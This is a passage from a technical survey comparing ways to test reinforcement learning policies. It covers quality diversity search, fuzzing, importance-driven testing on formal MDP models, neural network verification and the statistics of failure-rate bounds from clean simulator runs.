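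In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but its final states were the most spread out. Across all runs, they were on average 40% further apart than those from random testing, and across failing runs they were up to 50% further apart. Having fewer failures could explain part of the difference across failing runs, but not the difference across all runs, because every method had the same number of runs.

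Neither measure identifies the cause of a failure. On a 50-by-50 grid, a craft that touches down slightly further left can count as a new behaviour, although the policy made the same mistake. Two different mistakes can also lead to the same position and speed. A developer could check whether two failures share a cause by retraining the policy on one and testing whether the other disappears.

### How much depends on the features

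Mazouni and colleagues repeated the BipedalWalker experiment with three other pairs of features, chosen from measurements such as the force on the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how often both legs were off the ground. Novelty Search found about 90% more failures than random testing with the best pair, but about 20% fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites always beat random testing, by 11.5% to 30%.

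The difference makes sense because only the features guide Novelty Search, whereas low reward also guides MAP-Elites. Mazouni and colleagues recommend methods that balance the two. All four pairs came from earlier research on this robot, so the experiment doesn't show how MAP-Elites would do with badly chosen features.

A tester facing a new task can't know in advance which pair of features will work. Trying all four pairs would take 20,000 tests, and a fair comparison would give random testing the same number. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) criticises MAP-Elites for relying on predefined features and proposes an unsupervised alternative, though it addresses quality diversity search in general rather than policy testing.

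*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* uses features that need no knowledge of the task. The method runs 15 policies from each test state, measuring how much the states they encounter differ and how confident the policies are in their choice of action. These two numbers determine the test state's cell. Each cell keeps the test state from which the most policies fail, provided at least one succeeds, so every stored failure is avoidable under its fixed seed.

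The experiment compared this grid with a plain list of the 2,500 most difficult test states. It used four small video games and counted how many different states the policies encountered per test.

| Game | Most difficult 2,500 | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

The grid gave more variety in every game except Breakout, which is the simplest of the four and has no randomness. The method requires a set of good policies for the same task. A company that trains many versions will have such a set, but someone testing a single finished policy usually won't. The tests were also very short, since a policy failed only if its game ended within the first ten steps.

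### Runs with random events

Each configuration belongs in one cell when the seed is fixed. If traffic were random, the same configuration could lead to a safe drive in one run and a crash in the next, which would belong in different cells. The algorithm would then need a rule for combining the runs, and estimating the average reward would take many runs per configuration.

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to such tasks in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They run each configuration several times and use the runs to define a general behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task. They conclude that quality diversity search makes failures more varied "without significantly reducing fault discovery". This claim is more cautious than the one from the earlier experiments, where MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing in every task.

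### Two different results for MDPFuzz in Taxi

Mazouni and colleagues found that MDPFuzz revealed 27% fewer failures than random testing in Taxi, but in their own replication study it beat random testing on the same task. Both experiments used an 18-by-13 map, 5,000 tests and a policy trained with the same algorithm. They suggest that MDPFuzz did badly because it was designed for complex tasks and Taxi is a toy problem, but this doesn't explain why it did better in the replication, where Taxi was just as simple.

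A difference in counting could explain the contradiction. The fault-diversity experiment counted distinct failures, while the replication describes its measure only as the number of faults found. Taxi has few possible starting states, so a fuzzer that makes small changes will often test the same state again. If the replication included repeats, it could have counted the same MDPFuzz failure several times.

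In the standard game, passengers wait at one of four stops and travel to one of the same four. If the larger map kept these stops, there would be at most 234 × 4 × 4 = 3,744 starting states, fewer than the number of tests. Because some tests would repeat a starting state, random testing would try about three quarters of them, and no method could find more than about 36% more distinct failures than random testing. The group enlarged the map to prevent simple enumeration, so it may also have added stops, which would make repeats rarer.

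The mutations may also have differed. In the fault-diversity experiment they raised or lowered one value, for example moving the taxi to a neighbouring cell. The replication describes a mutation only as a change to the taxi's position, the passenger's position or the destination. If it allowed larger changes, these would help the fuzzer reach new failures. The replication also used 5 seeds instead of 10, and the two policies may not have been identical. The group has published the code for both experiments, so someone could test the first explanation by recounting the replication's failures without duplicates.

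### When failures are rare

The tasks in the fault-diversity experiment are small. Lin and colleagues have since tested MAP-Elites on policies that fail less than 0.25% of the time, including one for a simulated humanoid whose starting pose has 47 adjustable values. They measured the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Random testing | MAP-Elites | Prior Random Testing |
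|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 533 | 567 | 70 |
| Cart-Pole | 492 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,789 | 525 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 656 | 444 |

MAP-Elites was slower than random testing in three of the four tasks, although the differences in LunarLander and Humanoid may be due to chance. This is consistent with the LunarLander results of Mazouni and colleagues, where the searches found more failing behaviours than random testing only after about 2,000 tests. Before the first failure, MAP-Elites has no known failures to mutate.

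The rewards explain much of the difference between the other two tasks. In Cart-Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward can't show which ones came close to failing. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill within 200 steps, the policy loses a point per step. A slow climb earns less than a fast one, so MAP-Elites can use the reward to search towards starting states from which the car runs out of time.

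Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, doesn't use the results of earlier runs. The tester specifies which values make the task hardest, such as the strongest pushes in LunarLander, and the method tries those first. It then places each new test far from the earlier ones. Suppose a single setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tests so far are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test will probably be close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, rather than at 0.5, which is 0.2 away.

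This worked well because the tester's guesses about difficulty were good. Good guesses may be harder to make for city traffic. Lin and colleagues also report that their method produced the most diverse tests, but they measured diversity by how widely the test states were spread, which the method is designed to maximise. That measure doesn't show whether the policy failed in different ways.

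## Testing with a formal model, and the trade-off

Prior Random Testing did well because its users correctly guessed which starting states were hardest. With a formal model, a tool can calculate which ones are hardest. It can also calculate the best and worst that any policy could do from each state, which sometimes proves that a policy is safe in a state where it hasn't been tested.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses these calculations in a method called importance-driven testing. The method needs a finite MDP with all its transition probabilities, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, and a safety threshold $\delta$, such as 0.9. The policy passes in a state if its probability of avoiding failure from there is at least $\delta$. The method only queries the policy, giving it a state and recording the action it returns, without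 looking inside the neural network.

### Estimates that cover every policy

For each state, the method calculates the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe for the next $n$ steps that any policy could achieve. The optimistic estimate $e_{opt}$ assumes the best possible action in every state, and the pessimistic estimate $e_{pes}$ assumes the worst. Both are 0 in a state that meets the failure condition. In all other states both are 1 when no steps remain, and otherwise

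$$e_{opt}(s,n) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \cdot e_{opt}(s',n-1),$$

$$e_{pes}(s,n) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \cdot e_{pes}(s',n-1).$$

These formulas average over the possible next states, like the equation for a single policy's failure probability, but they use the best or worst action in each state instead of the one the policy chooses. If the number of steps is unlimited, a tool repeats the calculation until the values converge.

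Testing then proceeds in rounds.

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if $e_{pes} \ge \delta$, and as failing if $e_{opt} < \delta$.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close enough in every state (within 0.05 in the experiments) or the test budget has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much the next decision matters.
5. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states.
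6. In each of those states, delete every action that the policy didn't choose, and return to step 1 with the smaller model.

(The running text of the paper puts $\le$ where step 2 has $<$. With a threshold of 1, that would mark every state as failing. The pseudocode has the correct sign.)

For the ranking, the method works out how safe the best policy could still be after each action, $e_{opt}(s,a,n) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \cdot e_{opt}(s',n-1)$, and takes the largest difference between two actions:

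$$rank(s,n) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{opt}(s,a,n) - e_{opt}(s,a',n) \big).$$

A state ranks high if one action leaves a good chance of staying safe and another leaves little or none. If all actions leave the same chance, the rank is 0.

The verdicts in step 2 are proofs because the policy under test is always one of the policies that the remaining model allows. Its real probability of staying safe therefore lies between the two estimates:

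$$e_{pes}(s) \le 1 - P_\varphi(\pi, s) \le e_{opt}(s).$$

Deleting actions leaves fewer policies to consider, so the pessimistic estimate never falls and the optimistic one never rises. Once the method has queried every state, only one policy remains and the two estimates are equal. The procedure therefore always ends, though it may have to query every state first.

Pranger and colleagues call their choice of tests optimal, meaning that the method always queries the states most critical for safety. This is true by the definition of the ranking, but they don't prove that the method settles all states with the fewest possible queries. The ranking also ignores how likely the policy is to reach a state, so a dangerous junction that the car never drives through can come first.

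### Two states and one query

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model has two states in which the policy chooses an action. In state A, action a1 leads to state B, and action a2 ends the run safely with probability 0.95. In state B, action b1 is always safe, and action b2 is safe with probability 0.2.

Before any query, the best policy stays safe with probability 1 from either state. The worst policy picks b2 in B and a1 in A, so it stays safe with probability 0.2 from either state. In B, the choice of action changes the probability of staying safe by $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. In A, a1 still allows a probability of 1 and a2 allows 0.95, so the difference is only 0.05. B ranks first, so the method queries the policy there.

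| | Before the query | Policy picks b1 | Policy picks b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for B | 0.2 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Estimates for A | 0.2 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| Rank of A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

If the policy picks b1, its worst remaining choice at A is a2, which is safe with probability 0.95. This is above the threshold, so A is proved safe without a query there.

If the policy picks b2, B fails, since 0.2 is below the threshold. The decision in A now matters much more, because a1 leads to a state that the policy handles badly. The rank of A rises from 0.05 to 0.75, and the method queries A next. In a larger model, the search therefore works backwards from each failing state to the states that lead to it, until it has found the whole region where the policy is unsafe.

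### The same two states in a simulator

Now suppose a tester has only a simulator and always starts in A, and the policy picks a2 and b2. No run visits B, so the tester can't discover that the policy fails there 80% of the time. The probability of seeing no crash in ten runs from A is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the tester sees at least one crash even though A meets the threshold.

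The bad decision in B matters only if a run can start there, for instance after a handover from a human driver. A tester who can set the simulator to any state could start in B and would probably see a crash on the first run, but would first have to know that B is worth trying. That is easy with two states, but nobody can list all the states in a driving simulator, so guided searches have to use falling reward or predicted failures to look for states like B.

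Importance-driven testing fully evaluates this policy with two queries. The query in B returns b2, which proves that B fails. The query in A returns a2, which proves that A is safe with probability exactly 0.95.

### Results on grids, drones and city streets

Pranger and colleagues compared the method with two baselines. One uses the same model but queries states in random order, so the comparison shows how much the ranking helps. The other is random testing, which runs the policy from random states without a model.

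In the smallest safety task, a robot must cross a 7-by-7 grid without touching lava, and the tiles around the lava are slippery. The robot can face four directions in each cell, which gives 196 states. The threshold was 1, so the robot had to be certain of avoiding the lava. The researchers trained one policy from a single starting state. After 33 queries, or 17% of the states, the method had proved that this policy was safe in 145 states and failed in the other 51. Querying in random order took almost all 196 states to reach the same result, and random testing found only a few of the failing states. A policy trained from random starting states passed in every state where passing was possible, and the method proved this in a single round of at most ten queries.

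The drone task has 25,517 states. The drone must have a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching a goal without hitting a building or leaving the area, while wind pushes it around. The researchers tested five policies, one for each level of wind noise. For each policy, the table gives the number of states in which it missed the threshold although another policy could have met it, and the time taken to classify all states.

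| Wind noise | Avoidably unsafe states | Ranked queries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

The model makes it possible to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones exactly. The lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s$ is $1 - e_{opt}(s)$, which can be calculated before any query. The relaxation oracles are used without this number. Here the calculation even exposed faults in policies that had been designed to be safe.

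Random testing had 50,000 queries and used at most three per test, so it ran at least 16,667 tests. At a noise level of 0.75, an average of 613 tests failed, or at most 3.7%. A policy that only just met the threshold in every state could fail 5% of the tests, or about 830. A tester who saw 613 failures therefore couldn't tell whether the policy missed the threshold in any state, while testing with the model identified 15 states where the policy missed it avoidably.

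The ranking helped less as the wind got stronger. It made the method almost seven times as fast at the two lowest noise levels, but only 1.7 times as fast at the highest. Stronger wind may make more decisions important, which would leave fewer states for the method to skip. Differences between the policies could also explain the change, since each noise level had its own policy.

The method can also test performance by using expected reward instead of the probability of staying safe. In a model of part of Barcelona with 426 states, a car had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. One policy made wrong turns at several crossings. The method needed nine rounds of up to 15 queries to prove that another policy was optimal from every state, so it queried at most 135 states, or 32%. Ranking didn't save time for this second policy, since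 both orders took about ten seconds.

For the first Barcelona policy, random testing used 2,000 queries and found about 13 failing starting states. This comparison disadvantages random testing because a car that misses the deadline uses all 100 steps, so 13 failures would account for about 1,300 of the 2,000 queries.

A more important problem is that the comparison lacks a baseline in which the tester queries all 25,517 states at once and calculates the exact safety probabilities once. That might well have been faster than either version in the table. In the drone test that took 269 seconds, all the queries together took only 0.02 seconds, while recalculating the estimates in every round took about 74 seconds. Saving queries is worthwhile when each one is slow or when testing has to stop early, and neither was true of the drone.

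### Why clustering gives up the guarantee

The largest experiment used the Atari game Skiing, in which the skier must avoid trees and poles. The model describes the skier's position, the tilt of the skis and the speed, which gives about 2.2 million states. For models of this size, Pranger and colleagues offer a version of their method that groups similar high-ranked states into clusters and tests only some of the states in each, 20% in this experiment.

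If any tested state in a cluster fails, the method marks the whole cluster as failing. If none fails, it marks the cluster as safe, including the 80% of states it didn't test. This assumes that the policy behaves alike in similar situations, which is usually true, but nobody has proved it for the network under test.

In a cluster of 25 states, the method tests five. If the policy fails in just one of the 25, the method misses it 80% of the time. Even if the policy fails in three of them, the chance of missing all three is

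$$\binom{22}{5} \Big/ \binom{25}{5} \approx 0.50.$$

If the method wrongly judges a cluster safe, the error can spread, because the method then treats every state in that cluster as a place where runs end safely. This raises the estimates for earlier states, so they can pass as well. The tests also provide weaker evidence than a calculation would. The clustering version runs the policy from a state for a certain number of steps and checks whether it fails, and in a random environment a run can end well by luck.

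The opposite error, treating safe states as unsafe, wastes effort. After one failure, the method treats all 25 states in a cluster as unsafe, including those the policy handles well. Larger clusters overstate the unsafe region more, so in Skiing the method needed more tests with large clusters than with small ones. With an average cluster size of 25, it needed up to five times fewer tests than without clustering, about the saving expected from testing one state in five.

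The saving in time was smaller because the estimates still have to cover the whole model. Testing took about 86 minutes with clustering and 127 minutes without, so giving up the guarantee saved only about a third of the time in this experiment.

### Writing the model

Somebody has to write down the formal model's states and all its transition probabilities. This is easy for a grid with known slipping probabilities and much harder for traffic. Developers who train a policy in an existing simulator also have to make the model match the simulator. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) point out in *COOL-MC* that a policy trained in a simulator may be incompatible with a related formal model, often because the states, actions or even rewards differ.

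If the model is wrong, the proof can be wrong too. Suppose a2 is really safe with probability 0.85, but the model has 0.95. If the policy picks b1 in B, the method still reports that A is proved safe with probability at least 0.95. If the policy picks a2 in A, the real probability is below the threshold. Importance-driven testing wouldn't reveal this mistake because, without clustering, it never runs the policy. A simulator test might, since 100 runs from A would produce about 15 crashes where the model predicts five.

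Omissions in a formal model are harder to notice than wrong numbers. If the model contains no pedestrians, its proofs cover only streets without pedestrians. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists this mismatch between models and real systems as an open problem, since real systems face disturbances and conditions that change over time. A simulator can differ from the real world in the same ways, but its tests don't depend on a second description of the environment.

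### How states multiply

A state combines the values of several variables, so each new variable multiplies the number of states. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10-by-10 grid, and about 10 million on a 100-by-100 grid. From the second grid to the third, the number of cells grows by a factor of 100 and the number of states by a factor of more than 1,200, presumably because a larger map also needs a larger battery.

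COOL-MC is a tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, a model checker, which is a program that calculates such probabilities from a formal model. In one task, a vehicle has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The MDP has about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes.

The tool can reduce the model by querying the policy in every state it can reach and keeping only the chosen actions. The result is a Markov chain, which has random events but no decisions. For the 10-by-10 grid, this reduced the number of transitions to 29 million, and Storm could solve the model. Building the reduced model took 52 minutes, and solving it took about four. The calculation also worked on an 11-by-11 grid but failed on a 12-by-12 grid.

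Fixing the policy hardly reduced the number of states in this task. Exactly a million remained, one for each combination of three positions on 100 cells. A third obstacle would presumably multiply that by 100. The reduction is much larger when the policy reaches only a small part of the environment. In a taxi task from the same experiments, fixing the policy cut the model from 8,576 states to 252.

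Larger machines and better storage make it possible to check larger models. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, kept most of the model on a hard disk and solved models with up to 3.5 billion states. But a CARLA test state is described by 66 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be $2^{66}$ possible states, about 20 billion times as many as in the largest of those models.

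Merging states can also make a model smaller. Schmidt and colleagues look for the variables and values that cause a property to hold or fail, then merge states that share the same causes. For example, to check whether the taxi's battery will run out, a tester can merge many states that differ only in details irrelevant to the battery.

Merged states may have different transition probabilities. If a taxi gets stuck in traffic 5% of the time in one state and 20% of the time in another, the merged model can use an average, which gives an approximate answer, or keep the whole range, which lets a tool calculate the best and worst cases. These cases can be far apart if the merged states are very different.

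The method made many of their test models smaller with little loss in the quality of the best policy. However, it currently has to analyse the full model first, and that step fails when the model is too large. The researchers suggest working out the causes on a small version of a task and reusing them on a larger one. This worked in some of their experiments, but they don't claim to have a complete practical solution.

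### Learning a model from runs

If nobody can write the model, a program may be able to learn one from the simulator. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues did this in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) with a method called CASTLE. It starts from 2,500 recorded runs of a trained policy and has three steps.

1. Simplify each recorded state to a few important features and sort the results into clusters, 512 of them for LunarLander.
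2. Build an MDP from the sequences of clusters and actions. The observed frequencies become transition probabilities, and one cluster can become several states if the runs continue differently.
3. Calculate the best policy for this MDP, try it in the simulator, add the new runs to the data and build the MDP again.

The recorded LunarLander runs contained about 560,000 states. The learned model had 1,122, so a model checker can solve it easily. The policy calculated from the model landed successfully 81% of the time when the researchers chose the features partly by hand, but only 35% of the time when they used a standard statistical method. In most failed runs, the craft hovered near the landing spot instead of crashing.

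This shows that the learned model captures enough of the game to plan a decent landing, but not that its failure probabilities are accurate, which a safety proof requires. The model also contains only events that occurred in the recorded runs. CASTLE used 3,750 runs, including the later rounds. An event that happens once in 10,000 runs would be missing from all of them about 69% of the time, and the model would then treat it as impossible. A proof based on a learned model therefore can't account for events that never occurred in the simulator runs used to build it.

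A tester could still use a learned model's rankings to choose states that might be dangerous, and then run the policy from those states in the real simulator. Any failure found that way would be genuine even if the model was inaccurate. Pranger and colleagues plan to combine importance-driven testing with learned models in future work.

### Generating the simulator from the model

The opposite approach is to write the formal model first and derive the simulator from it. COOL-MC does this for models in PRISM, a language for describing MDPs. It turns the description into an environment with the usual programming interface, so developers can train a policy with standard software. The simulator draws each next state from the description without building the full list of states.

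The developer can then verify the policy on the MDP it was trained on, which rules out any mismatch between simulator and model. If the developer supplies a separate simulator instead, Gross and colleagues assume no formal relation between it and the PRISM model, and the verification result applies only to the model.

A simulator made this way can also be useful when the model is too large to solve, though it gives only an estimate. In deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues presented in 2022, the policy chooses the actions while a program draws random runs from the model. According to Mazouni and colleagues, its developers tried it on a simplified racing task, and it is now part of MoGym, a toolbox for training and verifying policies.

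The disadvantage is that the simulator contains only what someone could write as a formal model. A developer who needs realistic physics or camera images can't get them this way.

### Verifying the neural network

Step-wise checks, which need no model of the environment, rely on neural network verification. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes two main ways to prove that a policy never chooses a forbidden action within a given range of inputs.

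One method is to turn the network and the forbidden action into a set of logical constraints and search for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a concrete example of the fault, and if none exists, the property is proved. The search is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The other method is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs for the whole range of inputs. Suppose a car must not drive forward when there is an obstacle ahead, and it takes the action with the highest score. The tool finds that "forward" scores between 0.2 and 0.6 and "left" between 0.5 and 0.9 (all numbers here are invented). Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that the car never drives forward. The tool then splits the inputs in half and calculates tighter bounds for each half. In one half, "forward" scores at most 0.4 and "left"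 at least 0.5, and in the other, "forward" scores at most 0.5 and "left" at least 0.6. "Left" therefore always scores higher than "forward", which proves that the car never drives forward when there is an obstacle ahead. Difficult cases can require an enormous number of splits.

Some tools try to map all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action instead of answering yes or no. This is even harder, but a tester can save a lot of time by accepting a less complete answer. In the survey's comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP covered 91% of the unsafe inputs in 13 seconds, and RF-ProVe, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee, covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. For LunarLander, PREMAP covered 75% in 85 seconds.

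Proving that no run ends in a crash still takes a multi-step method, which combines the network with a model of the environment. One such method, by Everett and colleagues, calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each step makes the region somewhat larger than necessary. Over a long run, the region may grow to include a crash that could never happen, and the proof then fails even though the policy is safe.

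Importance-driven testing avoids this difficulty by querying the network in individual states, so the network's size and design hardly matter. But it requires a finite list of states, whereas bounding the outputs works for continuous inputs, where no such list exists.

### Choosing between a simulator and a model

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can write an accurate model small enough to solve. If so, a developer who tests in a simulator instead gives up a proof for little benefit. Otherwise, the developer may still be able to model part of the task, such as a single junction, and use a simulator for the rest. The table compares simulator testing with importance-driven testing without clustering.

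| | Testing in a simulator | Testing with a formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input needed | A simulator, a failure condition and some control over the starting state | A finite MDP with all transition probabilities, a safety threshold and a policy that always picks the same action in the same state |
| Scale | Works with realistic driving and robotics simulators; the time per run limits the number of tests | From 196 to about 2.2 million states in the experiments of Pranger and colleagues; memory and computing time limit the size of the model |
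| Output | Failing runs that a developer can replay if the simulator is repeatable | A verdict of safe, failing or undecided for every state, with bounds on the probability of staying safe |
| Meaning of a clean result | The policy didn't fail in the runs that were tried; other situations remain open | The policy meets the threshold from every state marked safe, provided the model is correct |

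## What a simulator test establishes

A single crash proves that a policy can crash, and if the simulator repeats runs exactly, anyone who has the test state and the seed can replay it. Passing runs would prove that the policy never fails only if they covered every combination of test state and seed, and each run checks just one. A tester who tries 5,000 of the 4 million pushes on the LunarLander map and sees no failure has left 3,995,000 untried, even if the ground stays the same in every run.

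A failing run is limited too, because it doesn't show how often the situation arises in use or, without a reliable oracle, whether another policy would have avoided the failure. The policy still failed in that run despite these gaps, whereas one new crash would refute a claim of safety based on any number of passing runs.

### Passing tests and coverage

Pranger and colleagues accept that search-based methods are good at revealing unsafe behaviour, but they argue that passing such tests gives no assurance of safety, "as they lack proper notions of coverage". In ordinary software, coverage has a clear meaning, because a fault in a line of code can't show up unless a test executes that line. This meaning doesn't carry over to a neural network, which runs the same code on every input, so a single test can execute every line.

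Mazouni and colleagues agree that coverage is especially difficult to assess for neural policies, and suggest measuring it by the diversity of the test results. In LunarLander, a tester could report how many of the 2,500 cells in the behaviour grid the tests have filled. But a filled cell shows only that at least one run ended there. The 4 million pushes on the map are spread over at most 2,500 cells, an average of at least 1,600 per filled cell. The policy may pass with one of these pushes and fail with another. MDPFuzz's density measure has the same weakness.

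Mazouni and colleagues also say that testing "trades exhaustiveness for efficiency", and so concede that it is not proof. The guarantee that Pranger and colleagues offer requires a finite model, and nobody has one for a simulator like CARLA. The Pranger group's criticism still applies to a developer who presents a test report with no failures as evidence of safety without saying how strong the evidence is. For random testing, the developer can calculate that strength with elementary statistics.

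### What 5,000 clean runs show

Suppose a tester draws each starting state at random from the situations in which the policy will be used, and gives each run a new seed. If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of such runs, the probability that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a clean series very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, and setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

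$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of $n$ runs would have no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
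|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.995% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.97% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 99.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 74% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 5% |

The first row applies to a tester who runs the policy 50 times from one state, as Eniser and colleagues do. If none of these runs crashes, the risk of a crash from that state could still be almost 6%. The last row shows that bounding the risk at one in a million takes about 3 million runs, or almost three years on one simulator at 30 seconds per run.

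Uesato and colleagues say that reasonable confidence in a failure rate of $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon$ runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\epsilon$ requires three times as many runs, all without a failure. A car company that can tolerate one accident per 100 million miles would therefore need 300 million miles without an accident.

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a drug trial with 300 patients finds no case of a side effect, up to 1% of patients may still have it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to tests of a policy. If the failure condition covers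 only collisions, 5,000 clean runs place no bound on how often the car drives through a red light. They also place no bound on crashes that take a minute to develop if every run stops after ten seconds.

The tester can also choose a stricter confidence level, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends when the rule of three is too rigid. With 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the bound after 5,000 clean runs rises from 0.06% to 0.09%.

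### How a clean result can mislead

The formula assumes that the tester reports every run. If one of the 5,000 runs fails, the tester can't drop it and report the other 4,999 as clean, and the 95% bound rises to 0.095%. If the developer retrains the policy to remove the failure, the old runs no longer count because they tested a different policy. The new policy also needs new test states, since it may have learned to handle the old ones without improving on others.

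Choosing among several policies creates a similar problem. Suppose a company trains 20 policies that each fail in 0.06% of runs, tests each one 5,000 times and releases one that had no failures. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 runs by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The company would then announce a bound of 0.06% for a policy it had picked because of a lucky result. Another 5,000 runs on the chosen policy, with new states and seeds, would give a valid bound.

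Fixed seeds also narrow the claim. If 5,000 random pushes on one piece of ground produced no failure, the bound would apply only to that piece, and the policy could still fail regularly on another.

The source of the test states matters even more, because the failure rate is an average over a distribution of situations that the tester chooses. Drawing LunarLander's pushes evenly from the whole map gives extreme pushes the same weight as gentle ones. The real failure rate may be much lower than the measured one if gentle pushes are far more common in use, or higher if dangerous pushes are.

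### A bound on the average and a proof for every state

A failure rate below 0.06% can mean that every situation carries a very small risk, or that the policy always fails in a few situations and never elsewhere. On the map of 4 million pushes, 0.06% is 2,400 pushes. The policy might fail on all of them, and a developer couldn't tell from the bound where they are.

A proof from a formal model covers each state separately, including states that random runs would never visit, such as B in the two-state example.

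Formal proofs and simulator tests may both involve probabilities. A proof that a drone meets a safety threshold of 95% allows one flight in 20 to fail, but an unlucky sample can't make the proof wrong. In a simulator test, a 95% confidence level means that a policy whose true failure rate exceeds the bound would pass the whole series of runs less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of runs are safe or that the policy has a 95% chance of being safe.

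Marzari and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey between formal guarantees and probabilistic ones, which give up worst-case certainty in order to scale. A bound on the average is enough for many decisions. For example, an insurer who wants to know the expected number of accidents per year doesn't need to know which junctions cause them. But a developer who has to fix the policy needs to know where the accidents happen, as does an official deciding whether it may drive near a particular school.

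### Why a fuzzer's failures don't give a rate

The bound of $3/n$ requires independent runs from a fixed distribution. Fuzzers are designed to use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, so their runs don't meet this requirement.

A guided search's success rate can be much higher than the policy's failure rate. In the humanoid experiment of Uesato and colleagues, guided search needed 33 runs on average to find a fall for the median of five humanoids, while random testing needed about 110,000. Treating the search's success rate as the policy's failure rate would imply that the humanoid falls in 3% of runs, which is more than 3,000 times too high. Likewise, the 4.7% crash rate among MDPFuzz's mutated CARLA tests depends on both the fuzzer and the policy.

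A fuzzer that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. If the search works well, 5,000 clean tests from it are stronger evidence than 5,000 clean random tests. But a guided search sometimes does no better than random testing, as happened with MDPFuzz in LunarLander. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, and we can't tell that from the clean result alone.

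Researchers who fuzz ordinary programs have studied this problem, which they call adaptive bias. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", treats fuzzing as an ecological survey in which each program behaviour is a species and each test is a catch. A standard method in ecology estimates the chance that the next catch will be a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the number of catches. If ten behaviours have each appeared once in 5,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new one is about 10/5,000, or 0.2%. *STADS* found that this "discovery probability" is a useful indicator of the risk that a fault the fuzzer could reach remains undiscovered.

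The estimate assumes that each species' chance of appearing stays roughly the same throughout the campaign, but a guided fuzzer changes these chances as it learns. According to *STADS*, the resulting error is large at the beginning and shrinks as new discoveries become rarer. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the probability of finding a specific error rises during a campaign, and they propose two classes of estimators that account for this. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that this adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a modern fuzzer could eventually cover.

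This work would help a tester decide when to stop fuzzing a policy. Even with a perfect correction, though, it would give only the chance that the fuzzer finds something new. Counting the crashes a fuzzer finds can't measure the chance that a car crashes on an ordinary drive, because the fuzzer tests unusual situations by design.

### Weighting the tests

A tester can still favour dangerous situations and get a valid failure rate by correcting for the choice afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a tester makes a situation 50 times as common in the tests as it is in use, each failure from that situation counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

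Write $p(x)$ for how often the starting state $x$ occurs in use, $q(x)$ for how often the tester picks it, and $c_t$ for the outcome of run $t$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimated failure rate after $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)} \, c_t.$$

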